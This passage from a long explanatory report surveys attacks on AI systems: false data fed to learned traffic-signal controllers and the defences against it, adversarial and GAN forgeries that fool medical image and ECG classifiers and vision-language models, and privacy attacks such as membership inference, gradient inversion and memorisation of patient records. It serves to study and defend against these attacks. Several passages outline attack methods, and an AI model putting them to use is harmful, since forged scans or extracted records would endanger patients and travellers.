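| Conventional controller in Jinan, half the sensors lost | 369 | 1,210 | 756 | 912 |

In the first row, MDRC cut travel time by about a quarter compared with RobustLight. In the second row, both defences made traffic slightly slower than it was with no defence, probably because the attack did little harm to that controller and the rebuilt data introduced errors. In the third row, MDRC helped, but a timetable that ignores the sensors would still have been much better for drivers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MDRC's gains don't appear in every case.

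Two of the attacks in the MDRC experiments are called adaptive because the attacker queries the controller and searches for the most misleading change. But those attacks target only the controller, not the controller combined with the repair model. An attacker who knew about MDRC could look for false data that still misleads the controller after the repair, perhaps a fake queue so much like ordinary traffic that the diffusion model leaves it in place. The experiments also applied MDRC to every falsified report, so the results don't account for attacks that a detector would miss.

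MDRC has at least been tested outside a simulator. The team took an hour of readings from twelve detector channels at a real junction, hid half of them, and had MDRC rebuild the missing ones, which it did better after a little training on local data. They also connected roadside radars, a server and a commercial signal controller at a working junction. Over 9.16 hours, the system produced a usable decision in 99.79% of its one-second cycles and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. The estimated processing time was 38 milliseconds per cycle, including 28 for MDRC, which the team measured separately. This suggests the method is fast enough for use at real junctions, but the run did not include any attacks.

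Cooperation between learned controllers might help too. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Signal Planning for Resisting Congestion Attack in Green Transportation*, a separate team (Li, Niu and colleagues) replaced I-SIG's planning algorithm, COP, with four learned controllers that share information across four simulated junctions. Under the late-car attack, total delay was up to 64.33% lower than with COP.

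Much of that advantage is unrelated to security, because the learned planner already had up to 44.24% less delay in normal traffic. If COP's normal delay is 100, the learned planner's is about 56. If the attack leaves the learned planner's delay unchanged, which is roughly what Li, Niu and colleagues report, then COP's delay under attack must be about 156.

Their learned planner resists this attack because it receives the number of cars queueing for each phase and the average delay, so one extra car adds one to a count. COP instead works from each car's arrival time, so one car due very late can stretch the whole plan. The team didn't test a false queue of 20, which would be a much harder test because queue length is the number that misled the learned controller in Cologne.

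### Limits that hold when detection fails

The hardware at an I-SIG junction enforces minimum and maximum green times even when every other defence fails. These limits guarantee each road some green time unless the plan skips that road's phase, but that minimum may not be enough.

Suppose a false queue keeps the main road at its maximum green of 40 seconds, while the cross street gets its minimum of seven. With four seconds of yellow and red after each green, the cycle lasts 55 seconds. Three cars get through from the cross street each cycle, or about 200 an hour. If 400 an hour arrive, the queue grows by more than three cars a minute and fills a 30-car block in about nine minutes. The simulated I-SIG jam persisted in much the same way, with the blocked left turn getting only its minimum green.

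Raising the minimum to 15 seconds would let about seven cars through in each 63-second cycle, or 400 an hour, which is just enough. But the junction would then spend 15 seconds on the cross street even when only one car was waiting there at night. Lowering the maximum would cut off real queues at rush hour.

A city could also cap how much any one source can influence the lights. In Cologne, halving the number of false cars allowed per lane cut the wait under the crudest attack from 28.4 to 17.5 seconds. But the cap also makes the controller underestimate real queues. With a cap of ten, it would count a queue of 20 cars as ten and let a road with 12 cars confirmed by road sensors go first. A sensible compromise would be to cap only cars that no independent sensor has confirmed.

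Capping the number of unseen cars I-SIG can infer is harder while few cars have radios, because it needs to infer many cars from a few reports. That inference let one false car create a queue of 17. A cap of five would weaken the attack, but I-SIG would also serve real drivers without radios less well. Chen and colleagues argue that any algorithm for this transition period is inherently more sensitive to false reports because it has fewer reports to work from.

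The last resort is a fixed-time plan, which ignores traffic data. In CCAT's article, Stern calls fixed-time signals "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity". False traffic reports can't affect them, but someone who breaks into the signal controller can still change the timetable.

Switching to a fixed-time plan can make waits much longer. In Cologne, switching would usually have lengthened the wait, because the learned controller beat the fixed-time plan under every attack except the white-box one that could falsify every number.

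False alarms also make drivers wait longer. Without an attack, the average wait in Cologne was 5.3 seconds under the learned controller and 38.9 under the timetable. If false alarms kept the junction on its timetable for a tenth of the day, the average would rise to about 0.9 × 5.3 + 0.1 × 38.9 = 8.7 seconds, an increase of more than 60%. An attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose by sending obviously false data until the junction falls back to its timetable. In Cologne, this would delay drivers more than a careful attack that nobody noticed.

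These figures probably understate how well a fallback could work. A well-tuned timetable may do better than the one in Cologne, and a junction with working detectors in the road could fall back to actuated control, which relies on the cars detected rather than on radio reports. The ranking was different in Minnesota, where Stern and Kiani found that the learned controllers did better than the fixed timetable when there was no attack and got worse as the attack grew stronger. At peak hours, every controller had difficulty keeping queues stable. A city would need to compare its own timetable with its own controller under attack before deciding when to switch.

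### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make some of these protections a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve it under the article, and a fixed-time fallback would qualify as one.

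The article's cybersecurity rules say that a system must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control several of the attacks covered here: data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't set a pass mark for these measures. For example, it doesn't set a maximum added delay or require testing against an attacker who knows the defence.

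Article 15 may not cover every learned signal controller. Annex III of the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A recital in the 2024 text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. AI that checks for conflicting green lights would seem to qualify. A controller that only tries to shorten queues, while separate hardware prevents conflicting greens, might not, even though it is the system an attacker would deceive with a false queue. A regulator could still count it as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, for instance by trapping ambulances in a jam.

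The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including road traffic, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

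## Can an altered scan, heart trace or record change a medical AI's answer?

Yes. In laboratory tests, researchers made accurate medical classifiers give the wrong answer on every image by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Others used AI to add tumours to scans or remove them, which fooled both radiologists and software. A doctor who looks at the scan can correct an error caused by invisible pixel changes, but a convincing fake tumour can mislead the doctor too.

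### From 95% accurate to always wrong

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) trained three classifiers for *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, modelling them on the best published systems of the time. The classifiers detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. The paper first circulated in 2018, and a related article followed in *Science* in 2019.

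The team attacked each classifier by making faint changes to individual images, using the method of repeated small steps described in the first section. It also attacked each one with a visible patch, computed by averaging over many images, positions and rotations so that it would work on almost any picture. The team designed the attacks on the target model itself for the white-box tests, and on a separately trained model with the same architecture for the black-box tests.

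The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier got right.

| Attack | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Faint changes, white-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint changes, black-box | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Visible patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible patch, black-box | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary patch, for comparison | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

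The ordinary patches came from real images that the model had classed most confidently as the answer the attacker wanted. They were far less effective, so the computed patches must do more than cover part of the picture.

Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so an accuracy of zero means that the attacker controlled every answer. Checking for low confidence would not have caught the attacks either, because the classifiers' confidence averaged 90% to 96% on untouched images and 100% on images with faint white-box changes.

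### Would a fraudster need any of this?

Finlayson and colleagues argue that money makes medicine an unusually attractive target. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and they cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some doctors already "upcode", choosing the billing codes that pay the most. Insurers respond by demanding proof of a diagnosis, and the researchers expect them to start demanding that proof from an algorithm.

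Suppose an insurer pays for skin surgery only if its software classifies the mole as cancerous. A dishonest dermatologist could add faint noise to photographs of borderline moles so that they always pass this check. An expert who later reviewed the photographs would struggle to prove fraud, because specialists disagree about borderline cases.

An outsider would have to break into a hospital's systems to change a scan, but a dermatologist who wanted to cheat would already have access to the image, because dermatologists take the photographs and send them in. An insurer could also cheat by altering mildly positive eye images to avoid paying for surgery.

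The dermatologist could more simply send a photograph of another patient's melanoma, but the insurer might notice the swap. Finlayson and colleagues point out that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or with past claims. The patient's own image, altered with faint noise, would pass both checks. But the checks only help if the insurer runs them and has something to compare, and upcoding doesn't require an image at all.

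Finlayson and colleagues describe a real fraud in which a Florida dermatologist performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures and was sentenced to 22 years in prison. Nothing in their account suggests that he had to deceive an algorithm. A fraudster would have reason to use adversarial noise only if an insurer relied on software for its decisions and had already blocked easier tricks. The researchers expected this to happen, but they don't name an insurer that worked this way.

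Drug trials may offer a better motive, though this scenario is also hypothetical. If a regulator let software measure how much a tumour had shrunk, a company could alter the scans slightly to obtain a positive result. The paper cites median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug within four years of approval. The altered images would still look normal if the company later had to publish them.

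### Heart traces that look the same to a cardiologist

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a wavy line. Attack methods designed for images work badly on ECGs because they move neighbouring points up or down by the same fixed amount, leaving square steps that no heart produces. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) found a way to hide these steps in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

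Their method replaces each change with a weighted average of the changes around it. In a simplified example, an attacker wants to alter six points in a row by +9, +9, +9, −9, −9 and −9, which creates a jump of 18 units in the middle. If each of the four inner points takes the average of itself and its two neighbours, the changes there become +9, +3, −3 and −9, and the largest jump falls to 6. Smoothing could also weaken the attack, so the method searches for changes that still mislead the model after smoothing.

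The attack targeted a neural network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting irregular heart rhythms. The competition supplied 8,528 recordings, each lasting between 9 seconds and about a minute, from a single pair of electrodes, as in a smartwatch. The network classified recordings as normal, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke), another rhythm, or noise, and was right on 88% of the test recordings. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly. Some changed from atrial fibrillation to normal with 100% confidence.

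Two specialists then compared 250 altered traces with the originals. On average, they thought 246.5 of the pairs showed the same type of rhythm. They also tried to pick out the altered trace in each of 100 pairs. They succeeded 95% of the time with the older attack method and 62% with the smoothed one, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

A cardiologist who read the altered trace would therefore usually reach the right diagnosis. The concern is devices that produce too many traces for cardiologists to read. But this was a white-box attack, and an attacker would need access to the recording between the sensor and the software. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers accept that this would be difficult with a real device such as a smartphone.

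### Adding and removing tumours

The altered heart traces still showed the true rhythm to anyone who could read them, but Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) changed the medical evidence itself. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. In a GAN, one neural network produces fake images while another tries to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the competition between the two networks during training, not to an attack.

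The team trained its own diagnostic model on most of a set of 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. On the test images, the model correctly identified 44 of 74 cancers and 319 of 364 normal images. The researchers then used the GAN to alter the images the model had classified correctly. The model classified 42 of the 44 cancer images as normal after the GAN removed suspicious tissue, and 209 of the 319 normal images as cancer after the GAN added suspicious tissue. In total, 251 of 363 answers changed (69.1%).

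It's debatable whether the model made a mistake in these cases. If someone paints a tumour out of a picture, "no cancer" accurately describes what is left. The model was better at telling cancer from normal images on the fakes than on real mammograms, when the forger's intended diagnosis was counted as correct. It scored 0.94 on the fakes and 0.82 on the real images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more robust model might not help much here, because the false information is clearly visible in the image.

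Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether images were real or fake. Between two rounds of testing, they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its fake version and the difference between them. The table gives the percentage that each specialist identified correctly.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes spotted before training | Fakes spotted after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
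|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29 | 30 | 94 | 85 |
| 2 (13) | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 3 (12) | 35 | 51 | 100 | 97 |
| 4 (7) | 71 | 70 | 94 | 95 |
| 5 (under 1) | 44 | 27 | 61 | 65 |

Training helped two readers, made little difference to two others and seems to have confused the least experienced. Reader 2 spotted more fakes afterwards but also rejected half of the real images, which would be unworkable in a clinic.

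The specialists weren't asked for a diagnosis, so the study can't show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. They also worked with reduced images of at most 1,728 by 1,408 pixels, while the originals were up to 4,096 by 3,328. The diagnostic model was the team's own, and it missed 30 of the 74 real cancer images before anyone altered them.

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, did test diagnosis. A CT scan is a three-dimensional image, and a lung scan can contain more than 157 million points. Their program cuts out a small cube, blanks its centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One version, trained on scans of large nodules, fills the gap with a likely cancer. Another, trained on scans of tiny harmless nodules, fills it with healthy-looking tissue.

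Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. The program had added cancer to 30 and removed it from another 30. The radiologists found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with fake tumours and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with tumours removed. On the 20 untouched scans, they made one mistake in 60 readings. These counts come from the paper's results table, because its percentages vary slightly between sections. The radiologists agreed that a third of the fake cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

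A lung-cancer model that had won a major competition in 2017 did no better. It found cancer in all 30 scans with fake tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. (The paper claims that the attack fooled the model completely, but its own table shows these four exceptions.)

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 new scans, including five with added tumours and five with tumours removed. This time the added tumours fooled the radiologists in 60% or 70% of cases and the removals in 87% or 90%, as the paper gives different figures in different places. The warning helped with added tumours, which leave something to inspect, but hardly helped with removed ones. The radiologists also raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers. These percentages are rough because there were only five altered scans of each kind.

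The team also tried a cruder method, pasting saved images of tumours into ten healthy scans. The one radiologist who checked them recognised every fake but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted tumours cut across airways and didn't match the grain of the surrounding image.

This kind of forgery suits insurance fraud better than invisible noise does, because it would also convince a human assessor at an insurer that doesn't use AI. Mirsky and colleagues imagine someone who takes out disability insurance, fakes an accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan.

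### A few numbers in a patient's record

Hospitals also use models that predict a patient's risk from records of blood tests, heart rate and other measurements. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a neural network that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. They used records from MIMIC-III, a research database of real patients.

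In an image, thousands of tiny changes can pass unnoticed. Thousands of small changes to a medical record could invent a new illness. If an attacker adds both high blood pressure and heart failure to the file of someone who has neither, the file describes a different patient. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for a few small changes, by minimising:

max(score for the present answer − score for the wanted answer, 0) + *λ* × (total size of all changes)

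The first part reaches zero when the wanted answer's score reaches that of the leading answer. The second part penalizes every change, and a larger *λ* increases the penalty.

Suppose the gap between the two scores is 1. Each unit of change to a recent blood-pressure reading closes the gap by 2, while each unit of change to an older reading closes it by only 0.5. The attacker can close the gap by changing the recent reading by half a unit, for a penalty of 0.5*λ*, or the older one by two units, for a penalty of 2*λ*. The search therefore changes only the recent reading.

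In the researchers' experiments, a small change could make the model classify a dying patient as likely to survive, especially if the patient was already close to the boundary between the two predictions. A typing error in the same place could mislead the model in the same way. The researchers intended their method as a safety tool. It gives each measurement a susceptibility score, so that staff know which ones to check twice.

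The formula keeps changes small but doesn't guarantee that they are medically possible. An attacker in a real hospital could only use values that a laboratory might report and that fit the patient's other results. Blood tests that showed failing kidneys one hour and healthy ones the next would make a nurse suspicious, even if they changed the model's prediction. These limits probably make the attack harder, as physical limits do for false vehicle reports, but Sun and colleagues didn't enforce them strictly, so their results don't show how much harder.

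Billing records may be easier to exploit because the attacker doesn't have to falsify anything. Finlayson and colleagues describe choosing codes that are each truthful but together trigger an unusually high payment, which a check for impossible values would not catch.

### Models that read images and answer in words

Newer medical systems often combine image recognition with a language model, so a doctor can ask about a scan and get a written answer. These vision-language models were trained on far more data than the classifiers of 2018, but faint changes to an image can still cause wrong answers.

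*When Background Matters* (2026) presents an attack called MedFocusLeak, which alters the background of a medical image but not the part that matters for diagnosis. The attacker first writes a false but believable diagnosis, then runs a search for slight background changes that push the model towards that text. The search also favours changes that shift the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) away from the diseased tissue and towards the altered background.

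A doctor who examined the tissue would see exactly what the scanner recorded. The danger is that the written answer would sound reasonable. People would distrust a model that reported a broken leg on a chest X-ray, but they might believe one that reported pneumonia instead of a collapsed lung.

The attacker may not need the model's parameters either. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes changes that transfer from models the attacker can inspect to others. In a case study, they led OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to misdiagnose a medical image, even though a person couldn't see any difference. OpenAI has since released several newer models, which may react differently. *VSF-Med* (2025), a framework for scoring the weaknesses of medical vision-language models, cites another experiment in which targeted changes made a model overlook a dangerous collapsed lung. (Written instructions hidden in an image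 can also mislead these models, but that is a form of prompt injection.)

Forging a whole image has also become much easier. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues had to collect lung scans and train each of their two GANs for 26 hours. By 2026, ChatGPT could produce X-rays that many radiologists accepted. *Alarming New Study* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), reports a test with 17 radiologists in six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. When the radiologists didn't know the study's purpose, only 41% noticed the AI images without prompting. Once they knew some were fake, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were 57% to 85% accurate on the ChatGPT images.

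These images were entirely AI-generated, and nobody altered a real patient's scan or tested whether the fakes led to a wrong diagnosis. In a hospital, a fabricated X-ray might not match the patient's earlier ones. The study's lead author, Mickael Tordjman, suggests the images could be used in fraudulent lawsuits, for example to fake a fracture. That seems more realistic than the elaborate insurance frauds imagined in 2018, because the fraudster needs only a chatbot and a claim that nobody checks against the original scanner.

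### What gets in an attacker's way in a clinic

The main obstacle is access, because an attacker has to make faint changes to the image file after the scanner creates it and before the model reads it. A patch is more flexible. Finlayson and colleagues suggest an eye doctor could attach one to the camera lens, but anyone who looked at the photograph would see it.

Hospital networks haven't always been hard to access. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues hid a small computer beside a CT scanner and used it to intercept and alter scans on the working network. They scanned a medical dummy, so no patient was at risk. The scan data wasn't effectively encrypted. The software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that its hospitals didn't normally encrypt such traffic. The test took place in or before 2019, and the hospital's defences may have improved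 since.

Saving a photograph in a smaller format can blur away an attacker's faint changes, but Mirsky and colleagues note that medical scans usually aren't compressed. Medical images are also highly standardised, so a digital attack doesn't have to survive changing light and angles as an altered road sign does. Han and colleagues added a little random noise to their altered heart traces and could still produce misleading traces from 87.6% of them. Noise from a printer or a second scanner might be much stronger, and none of the experiments above measured its effect. As with the altered road signs, whether an attack still worked would probably depend on whether the attacker had designed the changes to survive that noise.

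Scanning the patient again is a better safeguard because an attacker who had altered the first scan would have to alter the new one too. However, Mirsky and colleagues designed their program to run automatically inside a hospital network, where it could alter every scan of the same patient.

Not knowing the model also makes an attack less reliable. In the melanoma test, the model's accuracy on faintly altered images was zero when the attacker had the model itself and 37.9% when the attacker had only a similar one. The attacker with the similar model still knew the target's architecture. A commercial product might use a different design and prepare its images differently, which would probably reduce the success rate further. But Finlayson and colleagues found that most successful medical models used one of a few standard architectures, so an attacker might guess the right one.

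Human review is most useful against faint noise and least useful against forged tissue. A dermatologist can see that software is wrong to call an obvious melanoma harmless, but a radiologist can't see a tumour that someone has erased from the scan. A fake tumour will usually lead to more tests, which should eventually show that it isn't there, although the patient may go through a biopsy and weeks of fear first. If a real tumour has been erased, the patient may have no further tests until they become ill.

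Some diagnostic systems analyse medical images without a clinician interpreting them. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed the first in April 2018. A patient tested by such a system would depend much more on the security of the image file.

No confirmed attack of this kind on a working diagnostic system seems to have become public. The closest case is the permitted test with the dummy, which stopped before anyone made a diagnosis. An attack could have gone unnoticed, since a scan with a tumour removed would look healthy, and finding the cancer later would look like an ordinary delayed diagnosis. To detect the change, a hospital would have to compare the stored scan with an untouched copy from the scanner, which many hospitals may not keep.

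## Can a trained model reveal whose records it learned from?

A trained model can reveal whose records it learned from, though usually less reliably than the published accuracy figures suggest. In one test, a language model trained on hospital notes reproduced names and dates from them. But audits in 2025 and 2026 of models trained on large collections of health records found only weak traces of individual patients. Some apparent leaks are inferences from medical knowledge, which are equally accurate for patients whose records the developer never had.

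### How training leaves a trace

Models often do better on the records they trained on than on new ones, because a model with many parameters can fit details of one patient's record that don't help with other patients. Researchers call this overfitting.

Membership inference exploits the fact that a model usually makes smaller errors on records it was trained on. The attacker already has a patient's record, submits it to the model and measures the error, or loss. Suppose the model predicts which operation a patient had and assigns probability *p* to the correct one. A common measure of loss is −ln *p*. If *p* is 0.9 for one patient and 0.2 for another, the losses are about 0.11 and 1.61. An attacker who treats any loss below 0.5 as a sign of membership would guess that the model was trained on the first patient's record but not the second's.

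In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested a more elaborate version on hospital data. They used a public file of Texas hospital stays from 2006 to 2009, with 67,330 records covering diagnoses, causes of injury and general details such as age and length of stay. They uploaded 10,000 of the records to Google's Prediction API, a commercial service that trained a model to predict which of 100 common procedures was the patient's main one. The service answered queries without revealing how the model worked.

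To attack the model, they trained ten imitations of it, which they call shadow models. They knew which records had gone into each one, so they could train another program to tell from a shadow model's outputs whether a record had been in its training data. They then ran that program on the target model's outputs.

The target model was right on 66% of its training records and 51% of new ones, a clear sign of overfitting. For most procedures, more than 60% of the records that the attack flagged as training records had been used in training. The figure was above 70% for half of the procedures and above 85% for more than 20. The test used equal numbers of training and non-training records, so guessing would have scored 50%.

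### Why average accuracy misleads

Members, the people whose records were in the training data, are usually much rarer in practice than in a test. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidates, only 10 of whom are members. The table compares two hypothetical attacks.

| | Broad attack | Cautious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members it catches | 60% | 10% |
| Share of non-members it wrongly flags | 40% | 0.1% |
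| Members flagged, out of 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Non-members flagged, out of 990 | 396 | About 1 |
| Share of flagged people who are members | 1.5% | About 50% |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of each | 60% | 55% |

The broad attack has the better average accuracy, but it wrongly flags 396 of the 402 people on its list. The cautious attack misses nine of the ten patients but is right about half the time when it flags someone.

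Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found the same problem in real attacks. They applied a simple loss threshold to a model trained on CIFAR10, the small photographs from the first section, and got an average accuracy of about 60%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been surest of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. It was much better at ruling membership out, since the 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members.

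Low loss is a poor sign of membership because some examples are easy. A model may be 95% sure about a routine patient whether or not it trained on that patient's record. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask how confident the model should be about this particular record. They train many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without, and compute:

ratio = (likelihood of the target's confidence if the record was in the training data) / (likelihood if it was not)

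They first convert each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) so that the values from the shadow models follow a bell curve more closely. Suppose that for a patient with an unusual history, the converted values average 2 with the record and −1 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives the right answer a probability of 0.85, the converted value is about 1.73, which is about 41 times as likely if the model trained on the record as if it did not. For a routine patient, the averages might be 3 and 2.8. Even a probability of 0.95 is then about equally likely either way, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

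On the Texas data, with the threshold set to flag only 0.1% of non-members, the simple loss attack caught 0.1% of members, no better than chance. The new attack caught 33.2%. In the example of 10 patients among 1,000 candidates, about 77% of the people flagged at those rates would be members. However, Carlini and colleagues consider the Texas data too simple to support general lessons. The attacker also needs similar records and enough computing power to train the shadow models.

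Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, argue that papers on membership inference routinely overstate the danger by testing equal numbers of members and non-members. They estimate that an attacker who knew which Texas hospitals were involved would face about 30 non-members for every member. They read from Carlini's graph that Shokri's attack could catch 10% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. With 30 non-members for every member, only a quarter of the people flagged would be members.

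They also dismiss the stronger attack, writing that it reaches 95% precision for only one in 8,000 targets. Their own figures don't support this. In their table, the attack correctly identifies 20% of members and wrongly flags 0.01% of non-members. With 30 non-members for every member, more than 98% of the records it flagged would be members.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the Texas records were not selected by disease, so membership reveals only that someone went to hospital. The test shows that the method can work on hospital data, but not that it exposed anything as sensitive as a diagnosis.

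A similar attack has already affected medical research. In 2008, researchers showed that someone with a person's DNA could tell whether that person's data had contributed to a genetic study's published summary statistics. The US National Human Genome Research Institute responded by restricting access to such summaries, but later lifted the restrictions. Francis and Wagner searched for malicious re-identification of anonymised data and asked dozens of colleagues, but found no cases. They accept that this doesn't prove there have been none, since an attack on published data leaves no trace online.

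### Working backwards from a drug dose

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's output to infer something they didn't know. Francis and Wagner discuss a 2014 study by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues, who attacked a model that sets the dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The model bases the dose on clinical history, general details such as age and weight, and genetic markers. An attacker who knows a patient's dose and general details can run the model in reverse to predict one of the patient's genetic markers.

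Suppose the model recommends 5 mg for someone of the patient's age and build, but 1.5 mg less for anyone with a particular gene variant. If the patient takes 3.5 mg, the attacker can infer that the patient has the variant. (These numbers are invented.)

The attack predicted a patient's genetic marker 22% more accurately than guessing based on how common each version of the marker was. But it was only 3% more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients outside it, so nearly all of the 22% gain came from the general relationship between genes and dose.

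Francis and Wagner conclude that this wasn't a privacy leak, because a dataset can't leak the secrets of people who aren't in it. Shokri and colleagues had similarly argued that any useful medical model lets people draw conclusions about the whole population, and that its developer can't prevent this.

This distinction may not comfort the patient, since an insurer who already knows who the patient is and correctly guesses a genetic marker has learned something sensitive either way. But it matters for choosing a remedy, because removing the patient's record from the training data would hardly have changed the guess, while restricting access to the patient's dose would have stopped it.

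### Rebuilding scans from shared updates

In federated learning, each hospital keeps its scans and shares only changes to the model's parameters, but an attacker can sometimes rebuild the scans from those changes. Researchers call the technique gradient inversion.

The two-measurement classifier from the first section, *s* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5, shows how this can happen. When a hospital trains it on one patient, the gradient for each weight is an error term *g* multiplied by the matching measurement, and the gradient for the constant is *g* alone. For the patient with measurements (0.6, 0.5), *g* is about −0.45, so the three gradients are −0.27, −0.225 and −0.45. A server that receives them can divide the first two by the third to recover 0.6 and 0.5 exactly.

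If the hospital combines several patients in one update, the same division gives only a blend of their measurements. Attacks on larger networks use a search instead. The attacker starts with an image of random noise, computes the update it would produce, and keeps adjusting the image until its update resembles the hospital's.

*Differentially private federated deep learning for multi-site medical image segmentation* (2021) tested this on models that outline structures in medical images. The attacker took part in the training, followed its rules and had full access to the model. The attack worked much better when the attacker also had the patient's segmentation mask, an outline of the structure in the image, and on more complex models it failed without the mask. The mask would be hard to get, because a hospital would normally keep it with the scan.

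Other research also suggests the attack is fragile. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) found that a leading attack depended on two strong assumptions. Without them, it performed much worse and worked only on low-resolution images. The tests were not specifically medical, but medical images are often high-resolution. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) used updates recorded from a real federated system that classified medical images. These are a better guide to hospital practice than updates created for the attack.

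A rebuilt scan would not include the patient's name. Whoever runs the server would know which hospital sent the update, but an attacker would need another scan to compare it with, or some other information, to identify the patient. Medical images can be as distinctive as fingerprints, as Finlayson and colleagues noted, so a good enough reconstruction could be matched to another scan of the same patient.

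### Names and dates from hospital notes

A language model can reproduce its training text. For *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models to help with diagnosis, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They left identifying details in the records to measure the worst case.

One of the models, a version of Meta's Llama 3, reproduced 3,192 items that count as protected health information in the US: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers confirmed each item against the original record.

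This is the clearest disclosure of patient data described here, but the model didn't necessarily name 901 patients. The paper's example of a name is a doctor's signature on a report. A correct age could also be a lucky guess, which is much less likely for a full name. An attacker would need access to the model, and probably some text from the record to use as a prompt, to extract text this way.

Longer prompts produced more copying. With prompts of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), 2.29% of the outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the record, compared with 28.17% with prompts of 500 tokens. But the rate with the longer prompts was already 7.24% before the model had trained on any of the Yale records, so some of the matches were probably standard phrases.

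Removing names would help, but automatic tools can miss identifying details. Li and colleagues reviewed 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 30 protected items that their detection tool had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including histories of drug or alcohol use, family relationships and treatments. Even without a name, a neighbour might recognise someone from a rare treatment and a family tragedy.

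Stopping the training early may not prevent copying either. A second model's diagnoses kept improving until the seventh pass through the data, but its copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth. At the seventh pass, when the model was most accurate, 7.53% of its outputs contained a passage copied from the training text. By the tenth pass, that share had risen to 11.61%.

Developers often delete duplicate passages from the training data to reduce copying. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that near-duplicates also contribute to memorisation, sometimes 0.8 times as much as an exact copy, and that standard methods of removing duplicates leave them in place. The paper doesn't cover hospital records specifically, but the finding could matter there because staff often copy a note from one day to the next and change a few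 words.

### Synthetic scans that copy real patients

Researchers also generate medical images with diffusion models, the type of model that MDRC used to repair traffic data. Such a model may produce a near-copy of a real scan from its training data, so sharing synthetic scans instead of real ones may be less safe than it seems.

*A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which models trained on a small set of angiography images (pictures of blood vessels) leaked 59% of the set. Models trained on a larger set of knee scans leaked 33%. Researchers who have the training images can search for copies among the generated scans, but an outsider would have no easy way to tell which scans showed real patients. To identify the patient in even a perfect copy, the outsider would need a matching scan or other information.

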